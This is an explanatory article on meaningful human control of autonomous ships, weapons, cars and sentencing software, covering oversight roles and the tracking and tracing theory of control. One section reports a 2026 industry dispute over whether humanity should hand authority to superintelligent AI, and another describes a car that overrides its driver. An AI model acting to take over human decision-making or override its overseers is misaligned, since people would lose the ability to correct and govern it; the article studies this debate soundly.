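# Meaningful human control of autonomous systems

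## What meaningful human control is and why it looks paradoxical

Meaningful human control of an autonomous system is human influence that is effective enough to achieve its purpose, such as preventing harm or making it fair to hold someone responsible. An autonomous system, once started, selects and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. The phrase comes from a campaign over weapons that could choose their own targets. People now apply it to cars, ships, surgical robots, software that assists judges, and artificial intelligence in general.

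The *Marit*, an all-electric ship on the Oslofjord in Norway, is a small example of the problem. Its makers meant it to cross the fjord with nobody aboard, but in July 2026 it was still carrying two people, who could take over if necessary, while it waited for final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*. The plan for such ships is to have a crew on shore watch several at once. Normally, the crew's screens show only the most critical information. If one ship runs into difficulty, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several run into difficulty together, another shore crew steps in.

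Some reasons for taking people off ships are that crews cost money, officers are scarce, and a ship without a crew can be smaller and use less energy. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues describe the safety argument in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*: a person on board can both cause harm and suffer it, and software may react faster when something unexpected happens.

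In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, printed in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, every such ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) explains that this applies even when the master is not on board. The code is voluntary until a binding version planned for 2032, and it covers cargo ships over 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, according to *MASS Code*, an article from the marine engineers' institute IMarEST. It therefore does not cover a crossing inside Norway, but it clearly states what a regulator wants from people ashore. They should have ample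 time and sufficient information, and should always be ready to take over an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task".

That is a lot to ask of someone watching several ships on reduced displays. When the alert comes, this person has to build a picture of one ship quickly, from scratch, and may make the kind of mistake the software was supposed to prevent. The code's drafters saw some of this, since adding a second ship may reopen a shore centre's approval to run one. The person may also be too far from events to do anything. Albrecht and colleagues point out that bandwidth at sea is low, and that under water radio is mostly useless and sound signals arrive late. They describe the development as a circle in which designers exclude people to gain speed and safety, then bring them back to deal with the problems the exclusion caused. The system must either slow down to the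 person's pace or leave the person with only nominal control.

### The paradox in four claims

The difficulty rests on four claims:

1. Removing people makes the system safer.
2. Someone must answer for what the system does.
3. Answering for it requires control over it.
4. Control puts the fallible person back.

Together, these claims seem to leave no acceptable design, because human control of a ship brings back human error, but without it nobody is accountable for the ship. However, each claim can be tested or disputed.

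Claim 1, that removing people makes a system safer, is a factual claim that has to be checked for each system. Software that finds its own solutions in unfamiliar surroundings also produces failures that nobody predicted. *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) describes how Waymo's driverless taxis kept meeting situations they weren't prepared for as they spread to 15 US cities. Such reports show that machines make different errors from people, but finding out whether they err more or less than the drivers they replace requires comparing accident rates under similar conditions.

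The demand that someone answer (claim 2) is moral and legal, and its force varies with the use. Albrecht and colleagues think it may be non-negotiable for weapons, and conclude that if so, fully autonomous weapons are unjustified. For a self-driving car that is clearly safe enough, they find it hard to say what ethical objection would remain, and they would rely on testing and stricter governance instead. So even someone who finds the four claims jointly true can avoid the paradox by giving up full autonomy in weapons and the requirement that an individual answer for self-driving cars.

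Claim 3 ties responsibility to control, so whether it is true depends on what "control" means. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter on responsibility for autonomous weapons, notes that when people deny that humans are in meaningful control of an AI system, they sometimes mean only that nobody can be morally or legally responsible for its decisions. If control is defined this way, the claim is true by definition, but it doesn't help a designer work out which arrangement of people and machines would make someone responsible. If control means something more physical, such as a say in every manoeuvre, the claim is informative but doubtful, because an employer can owe compensation for a driver's mistake without having touched the wheel.

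Most of the recent argument is about claim 4, which assumes that controlling a system means performing or approving its actions as they happen. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, agrees that the claim is right under this assumption, because a weapon that needs a person to authorize each engagement loses the advantage of autonomy. Supervisors will also struggle to keep up when the system is fast and to stay alert when it is idle. But Trabucco also looks for control earlier, when developers set the bounds of the system's behaviour and planners decide whether to send it to an empty desert or a city. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues object that the usual notion of control presupposes micro-management. They would replace it with the relation of a commander to subordinates, in which the commander sets the aim and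 the acceptable risk and leaves the execution to others. For AI more widely, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures as ways to keep control without manually approving every action. On that account, control is a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines, and adding a human to the chain of decisions does not establish it.

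The tension is therefore a contradiction only if all four claims hold for the same person at the same moment. Suppose the *Marit* meets another boat at night. The software replaces a tired navigator's reaction in the next twenty seconds. The master may have decided weeks earlier in what wind the ship stays in port and what it does if its radar fails, and can answer for those decisions without steering the ship. People also make mistakes when planning, but a colleague has time to catch them before the ship sails. Earlier decisions can't resolve the tension when something happens that nobody foresaw and none of those decisions fit. Then either someone acts in the moment or nobody does, and the four claims come closest to all holding at once.

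### Degrees of autonomy and places in the loop

Autonomy is a matter of degree. The shipping news site gCaptain describes an IMO framework with four levels, from a conventional ship with software that supports the crew's decisions to one that decides without human involvement. The car industry's scale ends at level five, where the car does all the driving under all conditions.

A single number cannot fully describe a ship's autonomy, because autonomy also varies by function. The IMO code counts four things as control actions: acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and implementing it. When a ship approaches a fishing boat, software may detect the boat and work out that the two courses cross, a person ashore may choose to turn, and software may then move the rudder. On the same voyage, a remote operator may do all the berthing while the engines run unattended. The code allows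 the division of work to change between phases of the voyage, and calls for a description of which human or software agent performs each function and which one supervises it. An uncrewed ship need not be autonomous. People remotely operate *Reach Remote 1*, an uncrewed 24-metre vessel that maps and inspects the seabed.

Engineers describe a person's position relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene during the operation, though somebody decided to start it. "Human oversight" is a wider term that covers all the arrangements by which people monitor, correct or stop a system, including reviews after the event.

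In practice, the positions can be hard to tell apart. Trabucco imagines a near-future drone that spots enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that it will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authorization to strike. The operator is still deliberating with three seconds left. The drone fires two seconds later, and six noncombatants die. The operator appeared to be in the loop because the drone requested authorization, but since it fired without an answer, the operator had only a veto and about fifteen seconds to use it. Classifying a system therefore requires knowing what it does when the operator doesn't respond.

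Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee that a person contributes anything. Albrecht and colleagues compare the worst case to someone who presses a button every time a light comes on. Even an expert with enough time is subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that in military and other safety-critical uses, the human in the loop stops being a useful safeguard once they treat the machine's suggestion as beyond challenge.

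### Where the phrase came from

The word "meaningful" was added because of the worry about the button. Talk of "human control" over weapons came earlier. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds it in a 2010 statement by a group of experts and a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense, and credits the British group Article 36 with the full phrase "meaningful human control".

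In April 2013 Article 36, a group that works to prevent harm from weapons, published *Killer Robots*, which criticized a gap in British policy. A minister had just promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Yet a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, and called this entirely legal so long as the system assessed the legal principles properly. The two statements are compatible if "human control" is defined loosely enough. Article 36 observed that nobody envisaged a weapon for which no human set any parameters, so the minister's promise would rule out nothing if setting parameters counted as sufficient control. The group asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and attached a short list of requirements.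 Its position is hard to reconcile with later proposals to place control in design and planning, and this disagreement underlies much of the dispute over weapons.

In a briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) derived the concept from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that pressing a "fire" button on a computer's cue, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", is not substantive control. They wrote that the main function of the word "meaningful" was to signal that the concept still needed a definition, which the parties would have to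 negotiate.

That openness helped the phrase spread. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, soon told the Human Rights Council that people should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) applied the phrase to vehicles as well as weapons. The bibliography of *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on properties that developers could build into AI systems, includes work on truck platoons, surgical robots and smart homes. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes driving, medical diagnosis and judicial assistance as its cases. The same questions now arise for AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer and choose the steps themselves. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, where the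 phrase first caught on, has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", as Hepworth and colleagues note.

Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. UNIDIR noticed as early as 2014 that people were using the phrase without saying what the control was over, some thinking of the weapon as a whole and others of particular functions such as selecting a target. Outside weapons, there is often no obvious unit to control. For a surgical robot it could be each incision or the whole operation, and for an AI agent each command or the whole task. Albrecht and colleagues similarly complain that people who call for meaningful human control often don't say whether they want it for safety, responsibility or something else.

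## Stating what the human is there for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers who put a person into an automated process should state what the person is for, because different roles require different powers. Someone who has to correct a machine's mistakes needs the power to change its decisions, while someone who only has to explain those decisions needs to understand them but doesn't need that power. If lawmakers don't state the role, designers can't tell how much authority or information to provide, and nobody can check later whether adding the person worked.

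### Five purposes and nine roles

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, finds five purposes behind calls for meaningful human control:

- Safety and precision. A person may catch the system's mistakes, for example when its surroundings change in a way the designers didn't expect.
- Responsibility and accountability. Someone should answer for harm, or at least be able to find out why the system chose one option over another.
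- Morality and dignity. It may be wrong to leave some decisions to a machine, such as whether to kill a person.
- Democratic engagement and consent. The people whom a system affects should understand it well enough to accept or challenge what it does.
- Institutional stability. The appearance of human control can sustain trust. A backup driver may reassure pedestrians even if the car is no safer for it.

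The person's purpose determines where they belong. If it is safety, Davidovic thinks the choice between having them take the final decision, supervise, or just control when the system is used should be based only on evidence. If it is responsibility, there is more freedom, and even an arbitrary choice of person can work as long as everyone knows who it is. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a person to be the last link before the harm. The purpose also determines what the person needs to know. An operator who is there for safety may only need to know the common ways the system fails, to tell when to distrust it. Someone who will take the blame needs enough of an explanation to have good reason to believe the output.

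*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) illustrates this with Aegis, a naval defence system that can track and engage over 100 targets at once. The ship's commander chooses in advance among four levels of autonomy for different kinds of threat. Aegis might fire by itself at one kind of threat and wait for approval before firing at another. If tests show that waiting for approval makes the ship less safe against fast missiles, safety is not a reason to require approval.

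This rule is right, but evidence can settle the question only after someone has decided which errors count and how much. A defence system that fires more readily stops more missiles but is also more likely to hit a friendly aircraft. Tests can measure both rates, with and without an operator, but someone still has to decide how many missed missiles are as bad as one friendly aircraft shot down.

Crootof and colleagues start from what the person does, and list nine roles. The table groups them by whom or what the role serves.

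| What the role serves | Roles | What the person needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system's results | Correcting its output; taking over or stopping it in a failure; slowing it down | Power to change, stop or delay what the system does |
| The people it affects | Giving reasons; protecting dignity; helping people deal with the system | Understanding of the decision, contact with the person, and for dignity perhaps the authority to decide |
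| The demand that someone answer | Accountability | Power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision |
| Other interests | Standing in as proof that something has been done; keeping a job | Often just to be present |

A person may be there to correct several kinds of mistake. One is a factual error, such as a false accusation of fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused people of fraud and took money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent in cases a human had reviewed. Human review seems to have helped, if the two sets of cases were comparable, but it still left many false accusations. A person may also adjust a correct general answer to fit an unusual case. For example, software that estimates the risk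 of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a doctor who knows that the patient refuses them should adjust the estimate. A person may also correct bias, where the output fits the data but the data reflect unfair treatment.

Slowing a system down is different because it can succeed by making performance worse. A regulator could require human approval of every trade to curb high-frequency trading, and speed would then be the wrong measure of the approvers' work.

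Giving reasons can make a decision easier to accept or to contest. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But the source of the data affected their views far more, so using data collected for the decision at hand may increase public acceptance more than adding a judge would.

Officials are least likely to admit to the roles in the last row. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people now in the loop are stand-ins. They also point out that protecting doctors' jobs is a bad reason to keep doctors in the loop if their presence injures more patients. A role meant to provide accountability can become similar when an organization keeps a powerless person in it to absorb liability.

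All nine roles belong to someone inside or next to the process. Under Davidovic's democratic purpose, some control belongs to people outside the process, such as a prisoner who challenges a parole decision, and no operator can exercise that control for them.

### Should a machine decide to kill or punish?

If a machine becomes more accurate than any reviewer, the case for having someone correct it disappears. The dignity argument is meant to hold even then. Its premise is that people facing death or prison are owed a decision by someone who can understand what either would mean for them. A machine can't understand this and treats them as data, so its decision wrongs them even when it is correct.

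An essay on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, argues that litigants should be able to plead to someone who can feel what the boredom and violence of a prison stay would be like, and that whoever hears them must also make the decision. On this view, it isn't enough for people to collect information for a machine that has the real authority.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. In the weak version, the person protects dignity by doing something useful, such as considering individual circumstances or letting people contest the result. The weak version is easier to defend, but it would let software replace the human if the software could do those things equally well. Only the strong version rules out an automated system however accurate it is. Tal Zarsky,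 a legal scholar they quote, calls this stark view of automated decisions "neo-Luddite".

Suppose that software would wrongly imprison one defendant in a hundred and judges would wrongly imprison three. A court that insists on judges for the sake of dignity then jails two more innocent people per hundred defendants. Being jailed or killed by mistake is also an affront to dignity, and Crootof and colleagues accept that dignity sometimes has to be balanced against other harms, including other harms to dignity. A defender of the strong version can answer that an honest mistake by an attentive judge is a misfortune, whereas the machine's decision is disrespectful in itself. That would be a good answer if nobody knew the error rates, but a state that knows them and still picks the less accurate method has chosen the extra mistakes. It owes the people it wrongly jails a better justification than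 that a human made the decision. Dignity can justify some loss of accuracy, but it's hard to see how it could justify every loss, however large.

A wrong to someone's dignity also doesn't have to lead to a ban. *Just Strict Liability*, a law article, argues that giving a machine work that calls for human care can wrong people even when doing so is efficient and low-risk. It proposes liability without proof of fault as the remedy, which already applies to activities such as blasting. The machine could stay in use, and its owner would pay for the injuries. This remedy is more plausible for an injury that money can partly repair than for a killing.

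Those who want a person to decide have to explain what kind of decision would be enough. In CODE, an American program in which one person supervises a group of drones, the operator controls a search-and-destroy mission at three points, by drawing the area to search, confirming each target and accepting the plan of attack. Davidovic doubts that confirming a single target is morally very different from describing the permitted targets in advance, if the data are equally good. For example, an operator might approve firing at someone in enemy uniform who approaches a base with a rocket launcher, or might have told the base's defences beforehand to fire at anyone who fits that description.

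If the operator in the first case sees only the uniform, the launcher and the direction of travel, they have considered nothing about this particular person beyond the description. Distant approval can satisfy the dignity argument only if the approver could learn something more, such as that the person is trying to surrender, and could refuse because of it.

Development can remove that possibility unnoticed. Davidovic imagines testers who wrongly distrust a targeting system whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers take the confusing detail off the screen, and the testers then correctly agree with the system more often. Accuracy improves, but the operator's agreement now results partly from how the display was designed. Removing the detail is therefore a success if the operator is there for safety, but a failure if they are there for dignity.

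### Keeping authority over better decision-makers

While the dignity argument is about the person subject to a decision, the argument from self-government is about everyone who has to live under the system. On this view, people should keep authority over their common affairs even if a machine would manage those affairs better, because being good at making decisions doesn't give anyone the right to rule.

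In November 2026 this became a public dispute among the leaders of AI companies. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Mills describes their reasoning as being that it is irrational or even unethical to refuse once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Proponents compare this to driving, which they say people should do far less once autonomous cars are shown to be safer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

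Rivals objected to the whole idea. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had argued in an October lecture that much of the industry thinks machines will inevitably take over running companies and governments, whether or not it thinks this would be good. Ball rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy", but conceded that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

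Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and wrote that legitimacy and self-determination must come before efficiency and security. Castro reports that Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where faster decisions don't justify giving up self-rule. Amodei distinguished governing, which he said AI should not do, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he said more autonomy is often desirable and would save lives. Even for tasks, he would accept some limits, such as on AI that builds the next AI systems with too little supervision. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by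 its original report.

So the executives say much the same about government by AI, and the remaining dispute is partly about whether they mean it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with earlier public statements, but complains that AI companies in general reject a handover without having a better plan. Not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative Mowshowitz knows of that isn't at least as bad. Altman and Greg Brockman propose something in between in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

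Amodei's distinction is useful to system designers, but it is less firm than it looks. When a car drives itself, the passenger has chosen the destination and nearly everyone agrees that it shouldn't crash. Each decision to ration a scarce medical treatment is also a task, but thousands of them add up to a policy on who gets treated. Self-government then requires that people set the aims and can change or withdraw the system, but not that anyone approve each decision. People must also be able to use that authority. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". Voters who can't tell what a system does, or can't manage without it, have lost control of it even if the law still lets them switch it off.

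### One sentence, three answers

In criminal sentencing, the reasons for involving a human can differ greatly. Suppose software estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend and recommends a sentence.

If the purpose is accuracy, a court should compare the software alone with the software plus a judge, and keep the judge only where the judge improves the result. The person who improves it might instead be a clerk who checks the criminal record before the software runs, or a specialist who sees only unusual cases. Most defendants might never need a judge at this stage. The comparison works only for the prediction, because researchers can check whether people who were released reoffended, but have no similar way to check whether five years was a just sentence.

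If the human is there to protect dignity, every defendant needs a judge in the courtroom, after the hearing and before the sentence. The judge must be free to depart from the recommendation, even if departures make the predictions worse on average. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS on roughly these terms. Crootof and colleagues quote the court's description of the score as "merely one tool available to a court", parts of which a judge may reject. This protects a defendant's dignity only if judges actually consider the person in front of them.

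If the purpose is self-government, the people who matter are legislators and the voters who can replace them. Before any case begins, they decide what punishment is for, which sentences are allowed and how many people it is acceptable to jail needlessly to prevent one crime, and they later review the results. Nobody has to be present when an individual sentence is set, and a judge's discretion can even be a problem. American legislatures passed mandatory sentencing laws, which Crootof and colleagues compare to a rudimentary algorithm, partly to stop judges from treating similar cases differently. The courts later gave judges much of their discretion back, and federal judges who depart from the sentencing guidelines now almost always impose lower sentences.

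A statute that says only that "a human must review every sentence" leaves the judge to decide whether to follow a recommendation that she thinks is accurate but too harsh for the defendant.

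## Choosing a definition of control

A law that states the judge's purpose must also define what it means for her to be in control. Most definitions written for weapons list what an operator has to know and do. A philosophical definition from Delft in the Netherlands instead requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. By that standard, people can control a system without ever touching it, and having a hand on the brake may not be enough.

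### Lists of requirements

Article 36's 2013 paper set three requirements for each attack. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the system's reasons for proposing a particular target, the aim of the mission and the effects the weapon will have in that area. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

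Three years later, Roff and Moyes wrote a more general list that could apply to any technology. On their account, human control is greater if:

- the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that it fails gracefully and its operator can find out what goals it is pursuing and why;
- the user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the context;
- a person starts the technology while that information is still current, and something can intervene in time;
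- people know that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

These requirements are matters of degree, and the list sets no minimum. It is also more permissive than it looks. Predictability depends partly on the surroundings, so a commander can increase it by using the same weapon in a simpler place. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and the intervention can come from another system or process instead of a person, so an automatic cut-off could meet the requirement for timely intervention.

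*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 primer by the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, lists three elements of such control. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, must give them effective control over its use. This wording applies to the use of the weapon rather than to each attack, and it places more responsibility on the people who build and test it.

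An inspector could check most of these requirements from test reports, training records and the operator's display. But the lists don't explain why these requirements matter and not others, so they are little help when a system meets some of them and fails the rest. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) also points out that a person can have real influence over one part of a process but not over the morally more important parts. For example, an operator might be free to refuse any strike but have no say in how software draws up the list of targets.

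### Control as responsiveness to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took their definition from the debate about free will. Some philosophers think people are responsible for their actions only if they have a special power to escape ordinary causes. Machines have no such power, so on this view handing a decision to a machine might end human responsibility for it. Compatibilists think people can be responsible even though their actions have ordinary causes, as long as they control those actions in the right way. This view allows a machine to be part of how a person acts.

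The theory they adapted is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of "guidance control" (1998). Under this account, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A process responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of situations, the person would recognize a strong reason to act differently and would act on it. Someone with agoraphobia may recognize a strong reason to go out, such as helping a person in the street, yet find it nearly impossible to act on it. A process is the person's own if they accept that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but the process isn't their own because someone else gave them those reasons.

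Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition and ownership becomes the tracing condition, both of which they consider necessary for meaningful human control.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that if the reason had been different, the system would have behaved differently. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a weapon's sensors track whether children are near a target if they would report children if there were any and would not report them if there were none. The weapon must also track the commander's reasons, so if the presence of children is a reason for the commander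 not to attack, the weapon holds its fire.

A system can get every answer right and still fail to track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It learned to detect snow instead, because most of the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. It classified new photographs of the same kind correctly, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A test for tracking therefore has to vary the circumstances, and someone has to set a threshold for how reliably the system must respond.

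Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for the system. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to respond to reasons at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink when they knew they would drive.

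With complex machines, responsibility may trace back to someone other than the operator. A pilot, for example, should check before take-off that the cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do, but if a collision-avoidance system later locks out a pilot who checked properly, responsibility may trace back to the system's designers. Naming a responsible person in advance doesn't by itself satisfy the tracing condition. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Arbitrarily declaring the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not have achieved tracing, because that person also needs suitable training and a technically feasible way to act on the responsibility. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough for them to know how the system typically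 behaves or whether they need expert knowledge of its inner logic, and notes that the framework is deliberately vague about this so that it can fit different uses.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the system. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic engineering theories focus on the causal link between a controller and a machine. Tracking instead requires the machine's behaviour to vary with people's reasons. If a legislature lowers a speed limit and every automated car slows down, the cars are tracking the legislature's reasons, even though no legislator is driving them.

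The "system" also includes the road, the law and the people. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if planners give it a separate lane. So control can improve without any change to the car, and it can be lost when someone moves the car to another road.

### One crash under both conditions

In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot failed to recognize a lorry crossing its path and drove into it, killing the driver. Autopilot was at level two of the car industry's automation scale, so the driver had to watch constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla argued that the car had behaved within its known limits and that the driver had not monitored it properly, despite several warnings.

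*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applies both conditions to this crash. In one sense the car tracked the driver's reasons very well. It would have braked if he had pressed the brake and handed over control if he had touched the wheel. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that intention. It did not detect the lorry. Earlier, it had not detected that the driver was in no position to intervene, so it didn't slow down and stop in the emergency lane. Tracking therefore failed, and more automation would have improved it.

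Tracing probably failed too, because the understanding it requires of one person was split between the manufacturer and the driver. A manufacturer may know the limits of the car and of the people supervising it, but pass all responsibility to drivers through its terms and conditions. A driver may accept that responsibility but overestimate both the car and their own ability to take over in time. In this case, the name "autopilot" may have encouraged that mistake.

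A car can meet the tracking condition without meeting the tracing condition. Suppose that a later model sees crossing lorries, stops when its driver is inattentive and obeys traffic law in nearly all conditions, failing only in a rare kind of fog. Its engineers know about the fog but believe that drivers are responsible for watching out for it. Drivers accept the responsibility but have no way of learning about the problem. This car meets the tracking condition, if the regulator's threshold allows rare failures, but not the tracing condition. Its passengers are fairly safe, but nobody is well placed to prevent a crash in the fog or to answer for it.

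Now suppose that a fleet manager has trained on the original car. She knows that it can miss a lorry crossing its path and that people will rightly blame her for a crash. She sends it out on a road with crossings anyway, hoping that it won't crash. This case passes tracing, because one person understands both the car and her own responsibility. Her understanding doesn't make the passengers any safer, though, and the case fails tracking because the car would drive on at the same speed whether or not a lorry was in the way.

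The manager's case would change if she didn't care about crashes and wanted only to launch the service early. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons. By the same logic, the car would track the reckless manager's reasons. Whether the same car on the same road met the definition would then depend on what she wanted, unless the passengers' reasons also counted.

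### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires only that the relevant reasons be human ones. To sort them, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale of distance from the system's behaviour. When a car steers right, the nearest reason is the driver's intention to turn the wheel. More distant reasons include the driver's plans to leave the highway and get home, and the wish to be rested for work. Social norms and the aims of lawmakers are further away still. Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the action, while distant ones are more general and often belong to other people.

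They suggest that a car could follow a simple policy of responding to the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. They illustrate the policy with two invented drivers. Lucy distrusts automation and drives home by hand in thick fog. Her car lets her, until it has to swerve around a wreck she hasn't seen. John reaches the same wreck with the autopilot on. He knows he ought to stop and help, but tries to drive past. His car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and help.

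Lucy's case is easy because the car overrides her steering to serve a stronger wish of hers, to get home alive. John's car overrides both his steering and his plan to go home, for the sake of other people and a legal duty to rescue them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they aren't necessarily recommending such a car, and that a different policy could give drivers more freedom. They add that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons should take priority.

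Distance alone can't settle which reasons should take priority. A manufacturer's plan to beat its rivals to market is more distant than a pedestrian's intention to cross the road now, but it shouldn't take priority. A defender of ranking by distance can answer that traffic law is more distant still and protects the pedestrian. That works where the law already covers the situation, but there the legislature has resolved the conflict, not the distance scale. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that cars should follow all official traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. So before anyone can test a car for tracking, someone with the authority has to rank the claims of the driver, manufacturer and pedestrian.

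### The reasons people have and the reasons they ought to have

Suppose a driver who wants to get home presses the accelerator because she believes the road is clear, but a child is stepping into it. Her wish and her belief are her motivating reasons. The child's presence is a normative reason to brake, a fact that counts in favour of braking whether or not she knows it. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that much of the literature has confused the two kinds of reason by treating intentions, plans and goals as the reasons a system should track.

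Veluwenkamp thinks a system should track normative reasons, because the theory of guidance control is about them. A person with an irresistible addiction acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and believes it will make her high. But she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons to stop. A machine that carried out its user's mistaken intentions would have the same defect.

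This is convincing for safety, since nobody wants a car that runs over a child because its driver didn't look. But it brings control very close to good behaviour. A car that always did the right thing would pass this version of tracking even if it acted against the wishes of everyone who owned, rode in or regulated it. Kozlovski describes tracking as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to act as it should. If the purpose of control is self-government, what people actually decide has to count even when they decide badly. Veluwenkamp's reading also seems to reverse the verdict on the commander, because the commander's weapon ignores the strong reasons against an unlawful attack.

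The normative reading creates another difficulty, which Veluwenkamp raises himself. According to many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If braking would save a life, that is equally a reason for the driver, the manufacturer and a passer-by. On these theories, no set of reasons belongs to the driver in particular, so we can't tell who controls the car or who should answer for it by finding that it tracks the right reasons.

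Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses to this problem. Defenders of the framework could deny that reasons are shared in this way, which would require them to reject popular moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons and lose the support of the theory of guidance control. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that purpose, the option Veluwenkamp prefers. Baum and colleagues argue instead that reasons that come with a role belong to the person who has it. A professor, for example, has reasons to protect her students' time because she is their supervisor. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the framework to cases where someone has such a role.

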